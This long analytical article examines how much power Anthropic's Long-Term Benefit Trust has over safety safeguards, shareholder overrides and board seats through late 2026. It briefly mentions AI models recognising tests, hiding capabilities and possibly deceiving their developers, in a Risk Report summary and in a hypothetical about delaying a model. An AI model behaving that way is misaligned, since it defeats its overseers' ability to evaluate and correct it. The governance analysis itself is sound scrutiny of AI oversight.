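There is no sign that Cuéllar had the job in mind at the time. The January announcement included plans to return to Stanford University in the summer, which suggests that the offer came later. But any trustee who has to give up all financial interest in Anthropic while serving, and can then go straight into a senior job there, still has something to gain from staying on good terms with its executives. A waiting period between serving as a trustee and working for the company would reduce that incentive. If Anthropic has such a rule, it evidently did not prevent this move.

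The trustees' public statements have been warm towards the company. On leaving in January 2026, Bahl praised how seriously Anthropic's leaders approached safety, and Robinson was glad that the company was in the hands of people who cared deeply about its mission. People rarely criticise a company in a farewell notice on its website, so these remarks are weak evidence in either direction. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, closes with a commentary by the trust. This gives the trustees a regular chance to disagree in public, though in a document that the company publishes. Before the listing, loops noted that the trust did not have to make public filings about its agreement, so readers had little besides the company's announcements to judge it by.

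### OpenAI and the attorneys general

OpenAI's arrangement gives public officials a role that nobody has at Anthropic. When OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change. OpenAI signed a memorandum accepting the conditions that California's attorney general had set for not objecting.

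That memorandum secures the foundation's power over the commercial company's board and lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee require changes to safety procedures. According to Stokel-Walker, the committee can even halt the release of a model that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power.

An attorney general also has a reason to act when the guardians are too passive, while Anthropic and its investors mostly do not. Anthropic could not easily have obtained an attorney general's oversight by choosing a different kind of trust, because its trustees must take account of stockholders' profits, and a court would probably not regard that as a charitable purpose.

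Public enforcement also has weaknesses. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law, considers OpenAI's terms stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she points out that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made some exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer.

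An attorney general is a politician with many other responsibilities, and can agree to loosen terms as well as enforce them. One person interviewed by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement, should its structure make it hard to list on the stock market at a reasonable valuation. The public can at least vote an attorney general out of office, whereas at Anthropic only the other trustees decide whether a trustee serves another year.

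## What the trust can do when a safeguard is about to be removed

The trustees cannot order anyone at Anthropic to keep a safeguard. If an executive decides to drop one, the trustees have to find out, persuade the Class T directors to act, and replace any who refuse. A majority of the board then has to overrule the executive or appoint a new one, and engineers or lawyers have to put the safeguard back. The attempt fails if any of these steps fails, and the harm may happen before the safeguard is back in place.

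The trustees also have some direct rights over safeguards against catastrophic risks, such as those that stop a model from helping to make biological weapons. These rights come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on July 8. They do not extend to Anthropic's Usage Policy, which addresses other concerns through rules that customers must follow.

### When the trustees find out

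Stokel-Walker could not tell from Anthropic's prospectus who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Under the scaling policy, it is usually the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They make "the ultimate determination" about whether Anthropic has assessed the risks adequately and what it will do next. Anthropic publishes the reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. The two executives share the report with the board and the trust after approving it, so the trustees usually learn of a decision after it has been made.

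A Risk Report also describes Anthropic's current safeguards. Anthropic commits to either keep to that description or report noteworthy departures from it, generally in the next report. Executives can therefore weaken a safeguard before disclosing the change without breaking the policy, although Anthropic says it should try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

A change to a safeguard could take up to seven months to appear in a published report. Each report covers the company's activities up to a cut-off date, which can be 30 days before publication. A change made the day after the cut-off can be left out of that report, and the next one may not appear for another six months. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater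 risks. But these rules apply to new models and would not require an analysis when a safeguard on an old one is weakened.

Since April 2026 Anthropic has also had to brief the trustees regularly on its safeguards and risk analyses. This should shorten the wait, but the policy doesn't specify how often, and Anthropic prepares the briefings itself. The trustees' right to advance notice under the charter is unlikely to help if an executive quietly changes a safeguard without a board vote, because the right covers certain key actions by the board, as Morley and colleagues described it in 2023.

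Employees may be the trust's quickest source of information. They can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports and is told promptly if Anthropic confirms one that involves a material safety risk. The policy does not require anyone to tell the trust, so the trustees depend on a director or an employee to do so.

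Fewer employees may now be able to notice a problem. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company.

### Notice, consultation and approval

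The policy gives the trust several kinds of right, and only one of them lets the trustees stop something.

| Right | What it covers | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Regular briefings, each Risk Report after the executives approve it, and the company's safety roadmap | Any power to delay the decision |
| Consultation | Changes to the policy itself | Any power to stop the board from adopting them |
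| Review on request | An outside review, public or private, of all or part of a Risk Report | Any power to hold back a model while the review takes place |
| Approval | The choice of outside reviewers, and any Risk Report in which "marginal risk" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead | Other Risk Reports, and decisions outside the policy |

Marginal risk is the danger that Anthropic's models add beyond what other companies' models already pose. A company under competitive pressure will be tempted to argue that dropping a safeguard makes little difference, because anyone who wants dangerous help can get it from a rival. If Anthropic relies heavily on that argument, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, in addition to the two executives.

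This right applies to one of the most likely excuses for removing a safeguard, but the trustees could have trouble using it. The policy does not specify who decides whether marginal risk plays a major role. That decision presumably falls to the two executives, who could approve the report alone if they decided it did not. Anthropic also does not publish a Risk Report with every release, so a model may already be in use when the trustees vote.

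The board could also delete the trust's approval right over the trustees' objections, because the right is part of a policy the board can amend. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT" (the trust). The trustees' main remedy would be to replace the Class T directors who had voted for the deletion.

*The Wall Street Journal*, in the article that Bilanz carried, described the trust as able to block important company decisions. It may have meant this approval right or the trust's separate vote on charter changes. Neither is a general veto, so an executive does not need the trustees' permission to weaken a safeguard if the decision neither relies on marginal risk nor changes the charter.

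The right to choose reviewers may soon matter more. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. The trust can decide on its own that a report leaves out such information. Just before the listing, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If that part was the threshold for automated AI research, the trustees can now require an outside review by deciding that the public version omits important information.

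### Getting the board to act

For everything else, the trustees depend on the Class T directors. The trustees can explain their concerns and warn that they may not re-elect these directors, but the directors owe their legal duties to the company and its stockholders and need not follow the trustees' wishes.

The number of board votes needed to keep a safeguard depends on whether it has already been removed. The board must approve changes to the scaling policy, so the four Class T directors can vote down a bad one, and under Delaware's ordinary rule even a tie defeats it. If an executive has already removed a safeguard without asking the board, the directors have to pass an order to restore it, which takes four votes on a full board of seven.

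If one Class T director sides with the executives, the motion to restore the safeguard fails by three votes to four. If the trust removes that director, the motion still fails, on a three-to-three tie. The trustees therefore need a replacement who is ready to serve, and they have been slow to find one before. The seat that Kreps left in May 2026 was still empty in late October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report.

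According to the same summary, one of the trust's four seats is subject to an additional approval. If the trust chooses a director for that seat, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse its approval and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. If the director who sides with the executives holds that seat, the trustees may have to win an employee vote during a dispute over safety.

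If a majority of the board does agree, it can order the executives to restore the safeguard and dismiss a chief executive who refuses. But such a dismissal can be reversed quickly. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Stokel-Walker notes, he returned four days later and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. A critic of the directors nevertheless told Fortune that they had distrusted Altman on safety and had achieved the opposite of what they wanted, because he was still there and all the board members who cared about safety were gone.

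Anthropic's trust has one advantage over that board. If staff or investors forced the Class T directors out, the trustees would remain and could elect replacements. But the new directors would face the same threat from employees to leave.

### A filter switched off for one customer

Suppose a large customer asks for a version of Claude without classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers for help with weapons. An executive agrees, and engineers switch the classifiers off that afternoon. Anthropic's policy allows exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users, so the executive can describe the change as routine.

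The Responsible Scaling Officer is supposed to review major contracts for consistency with the policy. If the officer accepts the exemption, nobody has to take it to the board. The trustees might hear about it at their next briefing or from a worried employee. Otherwise they might have to wait for the next Risk Report, and Anthropic could omit the exemption from the report if it did not consider the change noteworthy. If the trustees ask about the customer directly, the company may be able to refuse to answer, citing confidentiality.

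Suppose the trustees learn that an exemption has left the classifiers off for six weeks. If four directors agree that the exemption is dangerous, the board can meet and order the classifiers back on, perhaps within days. If one Class T director disagrees, the trustees have to find a successor, which could take months. The classifiers would stay off in the meantime, and someone who wanted instructions for a weapon might need only an hour to get them.

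The trust could still make such a removal less likely. An executive who expects the board to find out, and knows that the trust chose most of the directors, has a reason to refuse the customer. This deterrence would leave no public trace, so the lack of any recorded intervention does not prove that the trust has had no effect. But it depends on a good chance of discovery, and the trustees have few ways to detect a change that executives want to hide.

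### A rule deleted from the published policy

The trust can do more when Anthropic removes a safeguard openly. Suppose the company wants to delete the requirement for outside reviews from its scaling policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have to draft the change, consult the trust and get the board's approval. The trustees would know about the proposal before the public did and could raise objections with the Class T directors. The requirement would stay if all four of those directors voted against the change.

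The trustees might not have long to make their case, because the policy sets no minimum consultation period. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but it can wait until then. If it waits, outside critics could respond only after the board had voted, and the trustees would have to argue without public support.

### The February 2026 revision

Anthropic made a much larger change on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect. The company had previously promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. If a model needed stronger protections than the company could provide immediately, an earlier version of the policy required Anthropic to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime.

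The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not promise to follow the industry recommendations alone. It still commits itself to delaying development or release in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
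- **All the relevant competitors have strong safeguards.** It will delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to drop safeguards would be greatest. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it considered that appropriate, which leaves the choice to the company.

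Anthropic justified the revision by arguing that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is reasonable, but any leading company could use it to justify continuing, and if they all did, none would pause.

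*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by AI governance researchers at GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than making a commitment the company would not keep. It values the transparency of the new Risk Reports, although they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. It also warns that other companies may use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The blog Parallax argues that the old rule's fixed ceiling gave Anthropic an incentive to misreport how close it was to reaching it.

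Other critics see the revision as proof that Anthropic cannot bind itself. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* compares the original policy to Ulysses' mast and accuses Anthropic of untying itself. The essay points out that the company was worth about $4 billion when it first made the promise. By May 2026 its valuation was more than 200 times higher, so a pause would have cost its stockholders far more. The essay concludes that only a board that answers to something other than the share price might still refuse the next training run, and the trust exists to create such a board.

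The public record does not show what the trust did about the revision. Neither the policy's changelog nor Anthropic's public log of updates records what the trustees advised or how the Class T directors voted. Anthropic probably had to consult the trustees before the board voted, since it describes the governance rules in its current policy as similar to the previous ones. A month before the revision, Zachary Robinson, one of two trustees then leaving, had told Anthropic he was impressed by how well the commitment to safety and public benefit had endured as the company grew.

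The trust was not in a strong position to stop the revision. It had only three trustees at the time, and at most three of the board's six members were outsiders it had chosen. If all three had voted against the revision, the chief executive might have been able to break the tie and pass it, as the charter of September 2026 would have allowed.

If the trust had already filled a majority of the board seats with outsiders, as it was entitled to, those directors could have blocked the revision on their own. They might also have supported it, as the trustees may have done.

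Anthropic gave the trust new rights in version 3.2 of the policy, nine weeks after the revision and 15 days after Narasimhan joined the board. The new version let the trustees request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and it made regular briefings compulsory. The trustees may have asked for these rights after seeing how little they could do in February, or management may have offered them. The trustees now have better information about the company's safeguards, but there are fewer firm promises they can hold the company to.

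### The Pentagon dispute

In its other major test in 2026, by contrast, Anthropic sought assurances from the Pentagon that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026).

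Anthropic kept its restrictions, which is good evidence that its leaders will sometimes accept serious consequences to keep a safeguard. It is little evidence about the trust, because the trust matters most when executives want to give in, and here they did not. The trustees have no documented part in the refusal. They may have encouraged it in private, or the executives may have needed no encouragement.

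If the trustees had wanted to intervene in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, they would have had fewer rights than they had over the February revision of the scaling policy. Anthropic has a duty to consult the trust about changes to that policy, but the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons are terms of use. The trustees would have known about the dispute because it was public, but the company might have been able to withhold details of the contract as confidential. The trustees could have pressed the Class T directors to reject the Pentagon's terms, but the directors could have done so only if they had a majority and acted before the company signed.

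The court case also suggests a possible drawback of a stronger trust. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A military customer with that concern might object even more to a supplier whose safeguards depended on outside trustees. In August, a federal court in California had instead found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

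### When the directors agree with the removal

The trust's majority offers no protection if the Class T directors believe a safeguard should be removed. They might have good reasons. A filter that blocks weapon designers may also block people developing vaccines, and a strict rule can take researchers' time away from more useful safety work.

Anthropic has loosened its scaling policy for reasons of this kind before. In October 2024 it doubled the maximum interval between its full assessments of a model from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had led teams to test frequently at the expense of quality. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees capable of stealing a model. It argued that so few people could do this that the overall risk hardly changed. Both technical explanations were plausible,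 but a director would have needed considerable expertise to tell whether they were correct.

The trust's directors have mostly run large companies. Narasimhan, who according to Anthropic has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, may have the most relevant experience. But a drug company has to convince a regulator that its product is safe, while Anthropic's directors mostly have to rely on the company's own evidence about itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases one of its main arguments on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. One of the limitations it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

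Directors may also come to share the company's view of its importance. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, described Silicon Valley to ABC News as a bubble in which people "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". Kreps wondered whether competition from less restricted Chinese models would lead American companies to rethink their guardrails. A director who believes Anthropic must stay ahead to make AI safe could vote to relax a safeguard and see this as serving the mission. Delaware's lenient test for such decisions would probably protect that vote.

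This is close to what Anthropic's critics think has already happened. On November 18, 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse the company of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February revision, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026). The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the institute's chair, Max Tegmark. They range from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they may not agree on what Anthropic should do.

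Anthropic answers the charge of racing with essentially the same argument it made for the February revision, that stopping alone would hand the lead to less careful companies. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the S-1, where Anthropic presents slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do together. He also reads Anthropic as claiming there that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI can help build better AI. Directors who accept both claims will rarely see a reason to delay.

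The trustees can replace such directors, but only if the trustees disagree with them. To form an independent opinion, the trustees can request an outside review of a Risk Report. The reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive a nearly complete copy of the report. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, and they may criticise the company as long as they do not reveal confidential information. If the reviewers disagreed with the board, the trustees would have a technical case from outside the company's own staff for replacing directors.

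## How stockholders could override the trust from 2023 to 2026

Before the listing, a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could change or end the trust without the trustees' consent. Trustees who had won an argument over a safeguard might then have lost their influence over directors. The risk depended on how many votes an override needed and who held them. Anthropic disclosed neither when it announced the trust in 2023.

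### Three ways to change the trust

Anthropic's lawyers, Morley and colleagues, described three ways to make a change that could materially alter the trust or its rights. The trustees could agree on the change with the stockholders. They could also agree on it with Anthropic's directors, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of those directors. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could make the change alone.

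Until November 2024, the trustees could make material changes with the directors' agreement. Once the trust became entitled to three of the five board seats that month, every material change needed the stockholders' votes. Otherwise, the trustees could have given allies a majority on the board and then agreed with them to enlarge their own powers.

Anthropic and its lawyers called the stockholders' power to act alone a "failsafe". The lawyers said it protected stockholders against the trustees' actions, and that such a novel arrangement needed some flexibility. The trustees choose their own successors, so if they became negligent or pursued a private cause, nobody could remove them through an ordinary vote.

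The lawyers also said the required supermajority would rise over time because Anthropic would gain experience of how the trust worked, and because the need for commitment would grow as its technology became more powerful. Stockholders could therefore correct an early mistake fairly easily but would find it harder to abandon the trust later, when the company had more to gain from doing so.

According to the lawyers, the Trust Agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the trust and the company all used "a single, harmonized set of processes" for such changes. Otherwise, anyone who wanted to weaken the trust would look for the document that was easiest to amend.

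### The votes the charter required

The first figures became public in June 2024, when the blogger Zach Stein-Perlman obtained the charter from the State of Delaware and quoted it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. To amend the charter's provisions on the trust, stockholders had to reach the "Transfer Approval Threshold", either through a group vote, in which three groups of stockholders each had to agree, or through a pooled vote, which counted all votes together.

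| Who had to agree | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group vote: voting common stock held by the founders | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Group vote: Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| Group vote: all other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Pooled vote: all stock with a general vote | At least 75% | At least 85% |

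Neither vote counted the Class T stock or the non-voting preferred stock. The percentages were of all eligible stock in existence, so not voting had the same effect as voting against.

Anthropic issued Series A stock in its $124 million funding round in 2021. According to a comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the investors that year included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds work on AI risk, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Because these early backers had their own group, later and richer investors could not win the group vote without them. However, early backers can sell their shares to buyers who might care less about the mission.

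Only the Series A requirement did not rise. It changed from a majority to "at least fifty percent", which would matter only if the Series A holders split evenly. The change may have been a drafting error.

Anthropic had written that the required supermajorities would increase "as the Trust's power phases in", but under the charter they increased only once, a year after the phase-in had finished. From November 2024 to November 2025, the trust was entitled to elect a majority of the board, but stockholders could still override it with the lower supermajorities. An investor might reasonably see this as a trial year, but for anyone relying on the trust to protect the public, it meant that the trustees reached their full power without the extra protection that was supposed to come with it.

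The word "supermajority" also fits the group vote poorly. Suppose that Anthropic's stockholders had 100 votes between them: 20 for the founders, 10 for the Series A holders, 40 for the other voting preferred stock, and 30 for everyone else with common stock. These numbers are invented. Until November 2025, the group vote could have passed with just over half of each group's votes, or about 35 of the 100:

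10 + 5 + 20 = 35

After the increase, it would have needed 50:

15 + 5 + 30 = 50

The pooled vote would have required 75 votes at first and 85 later. The group vote was much easier if the three groups were willing, and it excluded the common stock held by employees and others. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic's talk of large supermajorities would be "odd and misleading" if it referred to this rule, and wondered whether it referred to the Trust Agreement instead.

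### Who could have blocked an override

The founders had the strongest position in the group vote. If all seven held equal amounts of voting common stock, any four, with 57.1% of that stock, could have approved an override for their group until November 2025. After that date, approval would have required six founders, because five would have held only 71.4%. Any two founders could then have blocked the group vote, whatever the investors wanted.

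Actual holdings may have been less evenly divided. The charter also used the definition of "Founders" in the unpublished Voting Agreement, so the group may not have been exactly the seven co-founders.

From November 2025, anyone holding more than 15% of the voting power in the pooled vote could block an override, and the founders together may have been able to do so. Fried and Reiter cite a February 2026 report that each founder's stake was worth about $7 billion, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. The seven founders' stakes would total about $49 billion, or 12.9% of the equity.

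Only voting stock counted, however, so the founders' share of the vote could be larger than their share of the equity. If all their shares carried votes and 14% of the company's equity did not, their share of the vote would be:

12.9% ÷ 86% = 15%

If any more of the stock was non-voting, the founders would have had a veto over the pooled vote too. That seems likely, because neither Amazon nor Google, two of Anthropic's largest investors, held voting shares. Fried and Reiter make the same point more cautiously. They note that founders willing to give up financial returns could make an override difficult or even impossible, but that new funding rounds would dilute their holdings.

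At least under the charter's threshold, then, investors had little chance of using the override against trustees the founders supported. Trustees were most exposed when the founders and investors both wanted them gone, for example if executives wanted to drop an expensive safeguard, investors agreed, and the trust's directors refused.

### Other protections in the charter

Even if stockholders reached the threshold, they would still have needed the approval of 75% of the directors to change the charter's section on Class T stock. On a board of five, two directors loyal to the trust could have blocked a change. Two could also have blocked it after the board grew to seven, if the rule still applied, because six directors would have had to agree. The trust had two known appointees from May 2025.

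Fried and Reiter list Daniela Amodei, not Chris Liddell, among the directors the trust had appointed by April 2026, which supports Stein-Perlman's earlier guess. A founder would have been less likely to oppose an override, but two of the trust's other three appointees would have been enough to block one.

A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post asked how stockholders could call a vote against the trust once it had chosen most of the board. Under Delaware law, the board has to propose a charter amendment before stockholders can approve it. A board majority chosen by the trust could decline to propose one, and the trust also had its separate class vote.

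Another clause stopped the board from diluting the trust's majority by adding seats. According to Fried and Reiter, Anthropic could not change the size of the board without the trust's consent, unless it was adding seats and the trust would elect at least half of the new directors. The trust would keep its majority after any such expansion. For example, if it elected three of five directors and the company added two seats, the trust would fill at least one of them and have at least four of seven.

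Finally, Class T stock could be converted into ordinary common stock only with the trust's consent. Conversion would have ended the trust's power to elect directors. Stein-Perlman concluded that Class T stock would exist forever unless the trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not take away its holder's powers while it existed. He found this reading so strong that it "seems crazy", and he could not reconcile it with the article that let stockholders and directors amend the same provisions.

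The two provisions would be consistent if the stockholders' threshold applied in addition to the trust's consent, but that reading would not explain the stockholders' power to act alone. Under it, the trustees and a large majority of stockholders would both have had to agree to any change to Class T stock, which is the route the lawyers described as joint consent.

### The September 2026 charter

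Anthropic amended the charter again in September 2026 as it prepared to list its shares. After reading the new version, loops found nothing that let other stockholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share still required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock. So loops inferred that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the Trust Agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published.

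This appears to conflict with the lawyers' 2023 account. If the charter and the Trust Agreement used the same processes, and one of those processes was a stockholder vote without the trustees, readers should have been able to find it in the charter.

Anthropic may have removed the override from the charter after 2023 and left it in the Trust Agreement. Alternatively, the charter may never have contained a complete override. Stein-Perlman had found the same requirement for the trust's consent two years earlier, and the supermajorities that loops describes sound like the old group vote. On that reading, the charter set the voting thresholds and the Trust Agreement let stockholders use them against the trustees.

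Fried and Reiter's paper gives the second explanation some support. They had reviewed Anthropic's charters from 2021 onwards but still described the supermajority needed to end the trust as unspecified, so they evidently did not treat the charter's 75% and 85% figures as the required supermajority. The lawyers' word "harmonized" remains the best reason to think the Trust Agreement used the same figures.

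An override through the Trust Agreement could have avoided the charter's protections, because those protections belonged to the trust as the holder of the Class T stock. They did not guarantee that the same people would remain trustees. Suppose that the agreement let a supermajority of stockholders replace the trustees:

1. The stockholders amend the Trust Agreement and install trustees who agree with them.
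2. The new trustees use the Class T stock to remove the existing Class T directors and elect others.
3. If the stockholders want to abolish the Class T stock as well, the new trustees consent to its conversion.

The old directors could not have used the 75% board vote to block this, because the first two steps did not change the charter. When the trust's consent was needed at the end, the new trustees would have given it. Fried and Reiter similarly assume that stockholders who can amend the trust can also remove the trustees and the directors those trustees appointed.

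loops correctly expected another charter amendment just before the offering. The rules that apply now came with the listing.

### Stein-Perlman's criticism and his later revisions

In 2024, before he had seen the charter, Stein-Perlman first argued on his blog, AI Lab Watch, that the trust might be powerless. Anthropic had said that stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but had not published how large a majority this required. He suggested that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might control enough shares to reach it. If so, the trustees would keep their power only as long as they did nothing those investors strongly disliked.

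He also treated Anthropic's silence as evidence. He could hardly imagine how publishing a few percentages would hurt the company unless they were embarrassing. In that case, Anthropic would do better to stay vague than to disclose them, because it could keep citing the trust as proof that it would put safety ahead of profit.

The inference from Anthropic's silence was reasonable but not strong. Private companies seldom publish their governance contracts, and lawyers often advise them not to release anything they do not have to. But Anthropic was asking the public to be reassured by an arrangement whose most important term was secret. As a compromise, Stein-Perlman suggested that an outside auditor read the Trust Agreement and publish an opinion on it.

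He objected to the secrecy, but he accepted that other people might need power over the trust in case it collapsed or did something illegitimate, or to reassure investors.

Reading the charter in June 2024 reassured him a little. He found no major problem, but warned that he lacked the legal background to spot a well-hidden one. He thought the thresholds that applied until November 2025 were "pretty low". After that, he wrote, how easily stockholders could override the trust would depend on who owned the various kinds of stock. He thought the 75% board vote protected the trust well against charter amendments, but not against changes to the Trust Agreement.

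He softened his position further in the comments. He tried to work out how many votes each stockholder held and gave up, partly because only some shares from the 2023 funding round carried votes. But what he learned about the company's stock led him to tentatively call the threshold "super reasonable". He also came to think that the stockholders' right to enforce the trust in court was probably normal under Delaware law.

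His worry about Amazon and Google was much less convincing once it became known that neither held voting shares, because under the charter's rules they could not have voted for an override, however much they had invested.

By then he wanted Anthropic only to promise to announce major changes to the trust promptly, and either publish the Trust Agreement or let someone he trusted read it under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic published the agreement more than two years later, when it filed to sell shares to the public.

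### The override as a threat

An override can influence trustees even if nobody uses it. Stein-Perlman noted in his first post that trustees who know stockholders can remove their power may avoid doing anything the stockholders oppose. The trust would then look independent on paper and have no recorded conflicts.

Fried and Reiter describe the same effect and mostly approve of it. Their paper appeared in May 2026, a month before Anthropic announced it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. Fried said in an interview for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that trustees do not want to be thrown out. If investors really disliked a plan, he said, "I expect the guardians will back off". He thinks the trustees can push the company in a certain direction, but not too far.

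The paper compares this with OpenAI, where investors have no equivalent power. Holders of two-thirds of the shares that the OpenAI Foundation does not own can remove up to a third of the commercial company's directors in a 12-month period, but the foundation appoints the directors. OpenAI's directors must also consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, whereas Anthropic's directors never have to ignore profit and may prioritize it whenever they choose. Fried and Reiter therefore call OpenAI's guardians "fully insulated" from investors and Anthropic's only "partly insulated".

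They conclude that Anthropic is much less likely to suffer a conflict like the ones at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, and they expect any company that installs guardians in future to copy the switch. They acknowledge that a switch that keeps trustees from doing too much also makes them more likely to do too little. They also warn regulators that it would substantially weaken the guardians' ability to protect society.

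In response to that concern, Fried and Reiter say they expect stockholders to override the trust mainly when its directors are behaving unreasonably and few people would mind their removal. If humanity were actually in danger, most stockholders would probably not object strongly to the directors' caution, and those who did might hold back for fear of public criticism or government action.

This assumes that investors can tell a real danger from an unreasonable director, but with AI, people often disagree about whether a danger is real. Suppose the trust's directors want to delay a model because they fear it is deceiving its developers, while the chief executive believes that tests have ruled this out. Most of the evidence is technical and much of it is confidential. An investor who trusts the chief executive will think the directors are giving up billions of dollars over an imaginary danger,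 and could vote in good faith to remove them even if they are right.

Fear of public criticism may also have restrained stockholders less than Fried and Reiter suppose. Anthropic had to file charter amendments with the state, and anyone could order a copy. But nobody had to file the Trust Agreement, so stockholders might have changed it without outsiders finding out for some time. Stein-Perlman therefore asked for a promise to announce such changes.

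The threat probably affected some trustees more than others. They had no shares to lose and most had prominent jobs elsewhere, so being removed would have done them little personal harm. A trustee who cared about the mission had a better reason for caution, since losing a fight over one model would mean having no influence over the next. Such a trustee might sensibly wait for the most dangerous case before confronting stockholders, but could also keep postponing the confrontation, because a more capable and dangerous model was always on the way.

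Nobody is known to have tried to override the trust before the listing. Fried told Gioino that other companies might copy Anthropic's structure if it worked for 10 or 15 years, but the version he was describing lasted a little over three years.

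## Who can change or end the trust since the November 2026 listing

Anthropic adopted a new charter when it listed its shares, and power over the trust moved from outside investors towards insiders. The seven co-founders now hold a majority of the general stockholder vote. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the co-founders can overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees join them.

Other accounts of the new rules fit this conclusion, but the terms of an override remain uncertain, including how many founders and employees would have to agree. The charter and the Trust Agreement that Anthropic filed with the S-1 set those terms.

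### The five classes of stock

Only Class A stock trades publicly. Anthropic uses the other four classes to give particular groups either a vote or a financial stake, but not both.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights | When it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share on general matters, but 49.9% in total while Class F exists | Full | No set end |
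| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None | Uncertain |
| F | The Founder LLC (a single share) | 50.1% on general matters | None | After 90 days with fewer than three founders in the LLC |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, plus Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
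| T | The trust (a single share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors, but has no general vote | None | No expiry date |

General matters include stockholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

New public investors own only a small part of the Class A stock. Anthropic reported when the offering closed that they had bought 1.127 billion shares. Each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million, according to Lichtenberg, so together they own roughly 1.68 billion, about 50% more than the public investors bought.

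Zinner reports that after the offering Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%. Both hold Class N, which has no vote on general matters. The Public Benefit Fund, which also has no general vote, owns about another 5%, so holders of roughly a third of the company cannot vote on these matters. If Amazon sold its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares would gain votes, but the same 49.9% of the vote would just be divided among more shares.

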